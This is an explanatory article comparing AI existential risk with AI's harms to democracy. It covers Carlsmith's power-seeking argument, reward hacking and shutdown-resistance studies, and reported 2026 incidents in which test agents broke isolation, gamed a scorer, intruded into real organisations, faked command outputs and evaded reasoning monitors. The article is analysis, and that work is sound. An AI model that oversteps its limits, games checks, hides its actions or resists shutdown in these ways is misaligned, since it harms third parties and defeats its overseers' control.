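# Existential risk from AI and AI's harms to democracy: how the two concerns differ and why they are confused

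## What each concern is about and where it came from

The concern about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, including people's control over that future. The concern about AI's harms to democracy is that AI already in use damages elections, political communication and public trust. Politicians, journalists and researchers often voice the two together, but the concerns rest on different chains of cause and effect, and a person can accept either one and reject the other.

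Three weeks before election day, a campaign might release a deepfake in which the opposing candidate seems to admit to taking bribes. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Some voters would believe the video, some would share it, and a correction would follow a day or two later. Whether the campaign had broken the law would depend on where and when it released the video. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, according to KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026), so the same video would have been legal there two weeks earlier.

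In a hypothetical case, a company finds one of its AI systems doing something nobody asked for and orders it to stop, but the system has already copied itself to computers the company does not own, and it keeps running. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports a much milder real case from September 2026. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) reached the internet from a closed training environment, the automatic stop failed, and OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to stop the agent.

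### What makes a risk existential

Most later writers start from the definition of existential risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it happened, it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

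The second half of that definition covers much more than extinction. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as an endurable risk, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. He counts a repressive world government that nobody could ever remove as an existential risk, even with billions of people alive under it, because he classifies these outcomes by whether they are permanent rather than by how many people die.

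In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) named four classes of existential risk and complained that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity" (a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible), reaches it in a badly and irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good order and then ruins its prospects. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives a simpler list: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also rejects simply equating existential catastrophe with extinction, partly because the human species will die out at some point whatever anyone does.

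Bostrom explains why permanence matters so much with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and civilization might have a billion years ahead of it.

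Anyone who applies the broad definition beyond extinction must first decide which futures are worth having, as Bostrom conceded in 2002. People who agree that extinction would be a catastrophe may well disagree about a peaceful, comfortable world that stopped advancing. Bostrom's later scheme classes such a world as permanent stagnation.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and the differences matter in arguments about when AGI will arrive. Some researchers prefer a test based on work, in which "high-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence means a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

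Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The system does the task it was given, without malice. The error is in the goal, which left out everything else that people care about.

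Runaway AI is AI whose capabilities grow, or whose actions continue, beyond people's power to stop or correct them. Capabilities could grow this way if a system improved its own design and the improved version then did the same, faster. Journalists more often write that an AI has "gone rogue". *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), an article on the technology site Techdirt, objects that this wording treats software as a person and hides the real issues. The objection is fair, but whether operators can stop the software is a separate question, which can be answered without a theory of the software's motives.

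Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that runs for two and a half hours before staff stop it is far from meeting that definition. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they have little real control left.

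For the active kind, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions:

- The system has capabilities that would let it undermine human control, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, planning over long periods and resisting shutdown.
- It has a tendency to use those capabilities in harmful ways, whether through misalignment or because somebody instructs it to.
- People deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access to do damage, for example in power grids, financial systems or cloud computing.

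These conditions show why AGI is not sufficient for catastrophe. A system could match people at every cognitive task and still do what its operators want, or have so little access that its errors stay small. AGI is also not necessary, so whether it is near does not settle how large the risk is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that increasingly capable systems could conceivably lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. A system might be poor at most of what people do but excellent at one dangerous task. The permanent dictatorship on Bostrom's list needs even less, since surveillance technology that made revolt impossible might be enough to keep it in place.

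### What AI can damage in a democracy

Political communication is the exchange of messages among politicians, media and citizens through which people form political opinions and decide how to vote. Nearly all of it happens in language, as when candidates explain their policies, interest groups lobby, lawmakers draft bills and citizens argue. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) say in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that this is why machines that converse could matter so much to politics.

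The most familiar harm is false content: text, images or video that make untrue claims about a candidate, a policy or the voting process. AI makes it cheaper to produce. Impersonation differs in that it imitates a real person and relies on that person's credibility. In *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"*, CBS News reported that Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, complained in 2026 that an opponent's AI-made advertisement put "words in my mouth". Voices are especially easy to fake. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

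Persuasion is harder to classify, because democratic politics consists largely of people trying to persuade each other. Researchers often call it manipulation when the target is not fully aware of the influence, and rational persuasion when honest arguments lead someone to a belief they endorse as their own. Bengio and colleagues note that experts disagree about where to draw the line in practice. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate facts does what a good canvasser does, but one company's chatbot can canvass millions of people at once.

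AI can misinform voters even when nobody intends it to. A chatbot asked when the polls close or what a candidate has promised may give a fluent but false answer, which the user may have no reason to check. AI can also misinform officials. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) point out that legislators read their mail to learn which issues people feel strongly about, and that AI-written letters sent in bulk could mislead them.

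The last harm is that true content becomes easier to doubt. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, and the denial becomes more believable once everybody knows how good fakes are. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Because the liar needs only public awareness of deepfakes, not an actual deepfake, accurate warnings about them may add to the problem. Before the American midterm elections of 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported a broader fear among experts that voters may start to doubt what is real without any politician prompting them. According to Kreps and Kriner, believing nothing would be a reasonable defence for a single voter facing a flood of fakes, but a democracy cannot work well if many voters do it.

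Summerfield and colleagues group the possible harms into three classes. Epistemic harms affect citizens' ability to make informed choices, and include all the harms described so far. Material harms disrupt the workings of democracy, for instance when someone uses AI to overwhelm an election office. Foundational harms weaken the principles democracy is based on, for instance when AI helps a state watch and oppress its citizens or shifts wealth and power to a few people. The researchers also list a benefit for each class of harm, including automated fact-checking and help for citizens looking for common ground.

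### Two lineages

Bengio and colleagues trace the fear of uncontrollable machines to three founding figures of computing, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. Later writers most often took up Good's 1965 argument. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it stayed under control.

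In 2002, Bostrom placed this machine on a longer list of threats, alongside nuclear war and engineered viruses, and called them all existential risks. Computer scientists took up the subject in large numbers only later. Research plans for making AI systems safe appeared from 2014 onward, and many dealt with practical problems that current systems also have. In 2020, Critch and Krueger still knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They attributed this partly to the topic's origins in science fiction, which kept some academics away. Governments took up the subject in 2023, when the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series of expert reviews that Bengio chairs.

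The democratic-harm concern grew out of the study of propaganda and the mass media. Its turning point came in 2016, when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used data scraped from 50 million Facebook users to aim political advertisements at them during the American presidential election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union. Research on disinformation (falsehoods spread on purpose) and on influence operations (organised, usually concealed efforts to sway a public, often by a foreign state) expanded quickly afterwards. Many scholars blamed social media algorithms for sealing users off from opposing views. Later studies cast doubt on that explanation, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge, which is a reason for some caution about similar new claims.

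OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Scholars who had spent six years studying social media now had to consider software that could write the posts, and about half the world's population lived in countries due to vote in 2024.

Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists shaped the concern about existential risk, while political scientists, psychologists and media scholars shaped the concern about democracy. The two groups overlap. For example, Elizabeth Seger, of the British think tank Demos, worked on both the paper by Summerfield and colleagues and the review by Bengio and colleagues.

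### Five points of comparison

| | Existential-risk concern | Democratic-harm concern |
|---|---|---|
| What is harmed | Humanity's survival, or its whole future | Elections, public debate and trust in information |
| Who or what acts | Chiefly an AI system that pursues unintended goals | Chiefly people who use AI, such as campaigns and foreign states |
| Which capability it takes | Long-term planning, evading oversight, resisting shutdown | Producing convincing text, images, voices and video |
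| Whether people can undo the damage | No, by definition | Often, through corrections, courts or the next election |
| When people expect it | Once systems have those capabilities; estimates differ widely | Now |

The two concerns differ least clearly in who acts. People could deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control, and Bostrom worried that a small group might choose the first superintelligence's goals to serve its own ends. Harm to democracy can also be unintended, as when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date. The two concerns also involve some of the same capabilities. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the abilities relevant to loss of control, since a system could use it to talk its overseers out of shutting it down.

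The two concerns differ more clearly in whether the harm can be reversed, though the distinction is imperfect. Fact-checkers can correct a fake video, but a government that wins an election because of one may stay in office for years, and nobody knows how quickly voters who have stopped believing genuine recordings would trust them again. A society can still recover from these serious losses, as in Bostrom's example of the ten-year empire. They would become existential only if they led to a regime that nobody could ever remove.

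Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that an existential threat from AI was "neither plausibly imminent, nor necessarily plausible", while the consequences for democracy were "immediate and severe". Many writers reduce this judgement to two labels, "near-term" for the harms to democracy and "long-term" for existential risk. The labels once matched expert opinion fairly well. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that Critch and Krueger quote, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years.

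They fit badly now that some developers expect AGI within a few years. Companies also now face the problem of controlling AI agents in practice. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI halted the development of its models twice within three months of 2026 after agents acted beyond their instructions. And some of the damage to democracy could be slow. Summerfield and colleagues expect the foundational harms, such as a shift of power away from ordinary citizens, to be more diffuse and longer-lasting than the effects of a false story in an election campaign.

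## The case that runaway AI could end human control

The argument that runaway AI could end human control has several steps. Companies build highly capable AI agents, which speed up the research that produces their successors. Some agents pursue goals nobody intended, and they try to obtain money, computing power and freedom from interference because these help with almost any goal. The people in charge fail to notice or stop them, and permanently lose control. During 2026, AI companies saw small versions of the early steps in their own systems. Nobody has observed a lasting failure of oversight or an irreversible loss of control, so the final steps rest on inference.

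### Carlsmith's calculation

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans that accurately account for the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith's estimates cover the period up to 2070, a date he chose because many of his readers could expect to live long enough to check them.

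Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true, which is what allows him to multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
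| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his 65% for feasibility on forecasts of AI progress by himself, his colleagues and other experts. On incentives, he expected planning and awareness of power to be useful for many jobs people want done, but he left a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do those jobs well enough.

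Carlsmith explained his 40% figure for the difficulty of alignment at greater length than his other figures. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system in use has to behave well only in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities, watch it and train hard against any power-seeking they can see. He could not tell how often a flawed system would pass its tests and still look worth deploying.

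Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would cause serious damage, if they exist and attract buyers, at 65%. The threshold of a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thought damage on this scale was likely because companies and governments vary widely in caution. He expected smaller failures to come first, and the other 35% is mostly the chance that people respond to them in time. Permanently disempowering humanity is a much larger step, so he gave it only 40%. He said he had thought least about the last premise, that this disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Someone could reject it by expecting the AI systems to build a good future of their own, but he saw little reason to think that intelligence by itself leads to good aims.

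In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new factors, but the total in the table is easy to change. A reader who thinks that such systems already exist and that companies plainly want them can set the first two factors to 1. The other four then multiply to almost 10%, even if the reader's view of how dangerous the systems are hasn't changed.

Carlsmith called the numbers unstable and subjective. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises may give too low a figure, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability and because the conclusion could come true by another route. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such routes. He also thought the figure might be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

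### Capable agents and faster research

Researchers can now measure much of what Carlsmith had to forecast in 2021. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone, based on how long they would take a person. In March 2024, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic could manage tasks of about four minutes. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that the length was doubling roughly every four months, when previously it had doubled every seven.

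Forecast dates for AGI have also moved closer. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed the difficult test of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding standard, "Minimal AGI", which is a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 above one half and gave 65% as a provisional figure.

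Both men have inside knowledge of the technology, and both work for a company that benefits when people expect it to succeed. Academics have been more doubtful. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in early 2025, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before seeing what agents did in 2026, and the question was about whether those methods would produce AGI, not when AGI might arrive.

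There are also figures for the second link, AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research is carried out by its own model, Claude. Campbell (2026) reported the headline figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

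To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades, so the company's product graded itself. The sharp rise may also be partly due to the scale, since a task at which AI improves steadily jumps a whole grade when it crosses from "collaborating" to "leading".

Outsiders can only partly check how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace how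 METR reached its conclusion. METR also warned that much of the evidence had several plausible readings.

A doubling of speed is still far from AI that improves itself without people, which Anthropic has described as a future scenario. In a warning quoted by the technology site The Decoder, Anthropic said that rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Carlsmith's argument does not depend on this scenario, and he pointed out that such feedback loops can peter out. Speed matters to him because faster progress leaves people less time to learn from each failure before a stronger system arrives.

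The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that capability alone changes little. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing better methods, turning them into products, and getting organisations to change how they work. Methods can advance very fast while organisations take decades to change. Factories needed about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working routines around it. Hospitals and power grids change even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want proof. People would therefore have years of experience with AI in low-stakes work before anybody let it run something vital.

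This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden change across the whole economy. It is less reassuring about the AI companies, which use their newest models before any customer sees them. The most serious incident of 2026 chiefly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. In their more recent *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects.

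### Systems that pursue unintended goals

Developers train modern AI models by rewarding results they can measure, rather than by writing a goal into them. A model may learn to produce those results in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In an early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the course.

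Current models do more sophisticated versions of this. Companies describe some examples in system cards, the documents published with a new model that cover its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic cited two from its own cards in a later review of its models' behaviour. Claude Fable 5, running a simulated business, justified fixing prices with competitors, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer to search for users' login credentials.

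*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence of reward hacking but no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. That changed in the summer of 2026, though how much depends on what counts as power.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers, but it did not know which model had powered them. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got round both restrictions and set up a shared message board on an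 internal service. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, took limited private data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not learn of its significance. OpenAI uncovered the intrusion only after an alert on 19 July.

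METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, independently examined the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to their written reasoning, their most common purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on the test. One agent described the intrusion in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued for the sake of the goal.

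The cheating did not help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer the scorer required, but kept working for days to get past a further check that OpenAI's version did not contain.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did not have to break out of it because a configuration error had left the connection open.

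The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its reasoning and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic first judged the cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had received false information. It later judged the models more harshly, finding that they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research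 model's better conduct may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most re-runs.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case of similar behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI's models also acted without authorisation in the institute's evaluation.

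All these agents were taking security tests, most had been told to break into something, and the companies had removed or reduced the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore good evidence that current agents will ignore limits to complete a task, but they give little reason to think the agents have goals of their own. The argument for loss of control depends on systems continuing to pursue a result after the people responsible would want them to stop, as several of these agents did, and not on systems having their own goals.

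### Why power would serve almost any goal

An agent can usually do more towards its goal if it has more money, computing power and access, and it can do nothing if somebody switches it off. This is true whether the goal is to cure a disease or to pass an exam. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals converge on the same useful means. It explains how an AI system could come to seek power even though nobody trained it to want power. Carlsmith contrasted such a system with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup, as a power-seeking AI might.

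The Hugging Face incident offers some direct evidence of AI agents gathering resources. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group.

The evidence on whether AI agents resist shutdown is mixed. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when their instructions forbade it. But in July 2026 the agents trying to defeat the scorer recruited "sacrificial" agents, which deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer. A fixed drive to survive would not produce that behaviour. Instrumental convergence can explain both results, since it implies that staying switched on matters to an agent only when it helps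 with the agent's goal. That also makes the theory less precise than it first seems, because predicting what an agent will do requires knowing its goal.

The agents' aims also lasted no longer than the test. An agent with a short task has little use for power that lasts decades. Carlsmith listed such short horizons among the reasons damage might stay limited. Nobody has yet seen an AI system gather resources for its own multi-year plan.

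Narayanan and Kapoor say this part of the argument confuses capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Power depends on permissions, equipment and other people's cooperation as well as on intelligence. An extremely capable system can have very little power if its operators limit its permissions, audit its actions and can shut it off. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence always brings greater advantage. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

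The events of 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had granted, so operators cannot rely on withholding permission. But Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and isolation is the kind of ordinary precaution Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Carlsmith had already accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's point. A system trying to gain power would need computing capacity, money and often laboratories or factories, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. It would also face defenders with AI tools of their own. A system that outperforms the best individual expert would not necessarily outperform a large organisation. Carlsmith differs from Narayanan and Kapoor chiefly in expecting people to give AI systems a good deal of power voluntarily.

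### Whether oversight would hold

People could fail to see what AI systems are doing, or they could see it and carry on regardless.

AI agents already take too many actions for people to check them all. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. A live monitoring system blocked about one in every 47,000 of their actions. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. AI therefore does nearly all the supervision of AI, and how well this works depends on how good the monitors are.

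Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model insisted in its reasoning that everything was a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Tests before the model's release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Tests are even less informative if models can recognise them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

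Training can make the problem worse. Carlsmith pointed out that penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that somebody would detect. As systems improve, visible misbehaviour could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained, and developers might mistake the decline for success.

So far, AI agents' attempts at concealment have been clumsy. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which agents overstepped their task and hid something about it. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. In the Hugging Face case, Greenblatt found faked command outputs in more than 7% of the agents' records. The fakes were all easy to spot, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

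METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to detect and remove. METR expected that to become easier within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without public notice, so METR could not have published findings that a company was determined to hide.

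In these findings, oversight works when somebody applies it. The argument for loss of control rests on the prediction that agents will get better at concealment faster than monitors get better at detection. The evidence so far does not settle whether they will.

People may also go ahead with AI even if they see the danger. Carlsmith imagined scientists who breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for anyone who offers the right rewards, but would take power for themselves if they had the chance. He thought the pressure to use them in a pandemic would be enormous, and that anyone who refused would fall behind rivals who used them.

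He expected early failures, which he called warning shots, but doubted that they would be enough. Developers might correct the behaviour they had seen but miss its cause, and less cautious companies might press on. He compared this to climate change: scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have still not solved the problem.

OpenAI used the same phrase, "warning shot", for the Hugging Face incident. The company locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed major training runs and tightened its security. There are also signs of improvement at Anthropic. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warned that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, and 30% is still a poor result for a system with access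 to anything important. Carlsmith had expected some correction of this kind, noting that countries had held back from human cloning and that accidents had led some of them to cut back on nuclear power.

### Whether people could recover

A serious failure of oversight could still be temporary. The argument therefore requires AI systems to keep their power while people who know about them try to take it back. Nothing comparable has happened, so the case rests on analogies and reasoning about what such systems could do.

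Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to a 2023 public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, but ask how it could kill everyone. Species have wiped out others by competing for the same resources, hunting them, or changing their environment. AI does none of these on its own at present. People supply its electricity, chips and data centres, so, they argue, a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive.

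That would change only if machines ran the whole chain of production, from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, because robotics advances far more slowly than software. Each step would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene. Weapons of mass destruction under autonomous control would be a faster route, but governments would first have to build them, and such weapons would be dangerous even with unintelligent software. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

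One reply is that an AI system that depends on people needs their work but may not need to leave them in charge. Carlsmith observed that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in their future. An AI system might gain influence mainly by peaceful means, selling useful services and paying people to do physical work for it. If it had copied itself widely enough, people might have to shut down the internet to remove it, and might decide that the disruption would be too great. They could try to share power with it instead, but Carlsmith doubted that this would be stable.

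Another reply is that a checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and are willing to stop there. Richards and colleagues consider whether AI could manipulate people into building what it needs. They propose countering this with public education and tools against manipulation, modelled on existing defences against online fraud. Those measures are worth having, but their success against human fraudsters is little evidence that they would work against a system much better at persuasion than any human.

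The physical objection makes sudden extinction hard to believe while people still run the factories. It has less force against a permanent loss of control that people survive, which also counts as existential. In that case, people would still be alive and needed, but no experiment can show in advance whether they could organise to take back control.

### What experts estimate

Because no one has observed the final steps, many writers turn to surveys. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

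The figure depends on the wording. Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. An outcome with a named cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause, so the difference comes from how people answer such questions. Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It did not give a 50% chance that they could take over every occupation until 2116, although the two milestones are close in meaning.

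Only about 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it. Those who replied may have cared more about the subject, or had more time, than those who did not. Being good at building AI also does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

People with a record of accurate forecasting gave much lower estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports on a 2022 tournament that brought these forecasters together with specialists in each risk. The median forecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. However, good forecasters build their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

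In a newer and smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field questioned 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that might escape control. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Many experts who give an opinion on the risk may therefore never have encountered a central step of the argument for it. Those who know the argument best are not a neutral sample either. Carlsmith acknowledged that most of the people he discussed it with, many of them friends and colleagues, took part because they were already worried.

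## Fake content and chatbot answers in real elections

Researchers can check fears about AI and elections against real campaigns, which nobody can do for the final steps towards a loss of human control. Many countries held national elections in 2024 and 2025, and the United States held midterms in November 2026. AI-made material became more common over this period, but there is little evidence that it decided a national result.

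### From a fake to a changed result

A fake video or a false answer changes an election only if it gets through every step of a chain.

| Step | What has to happen | What often prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Someone makes a fake, or a chatbot generates a false answer | Very little, now that the tools are cheap |
| Distribution | It appears on a platform, a news site or television | Platforms remove it or editors reject it |
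| Exposure | People who can vote in that election see it | Most posts reach few people |
| Belief | They accept it as true | They spot the fake, see a correction or distrust the source |
| Vote | They switch candidates, or stay at home | Most have already made up their minds |
| Result | The changed votes exceed the winner's margin | Few elections are that close |

A fake video can get many views and change few votes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video gets a million views and reaches 100,000 different voters in the relevant state. If one in five of them believes it, and one believer in fifty switches sides, 400 votes change. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 800. A false answer about when the polls close needs fewer steps, because it can lose a candidate a vote without changing anyone's opinion.

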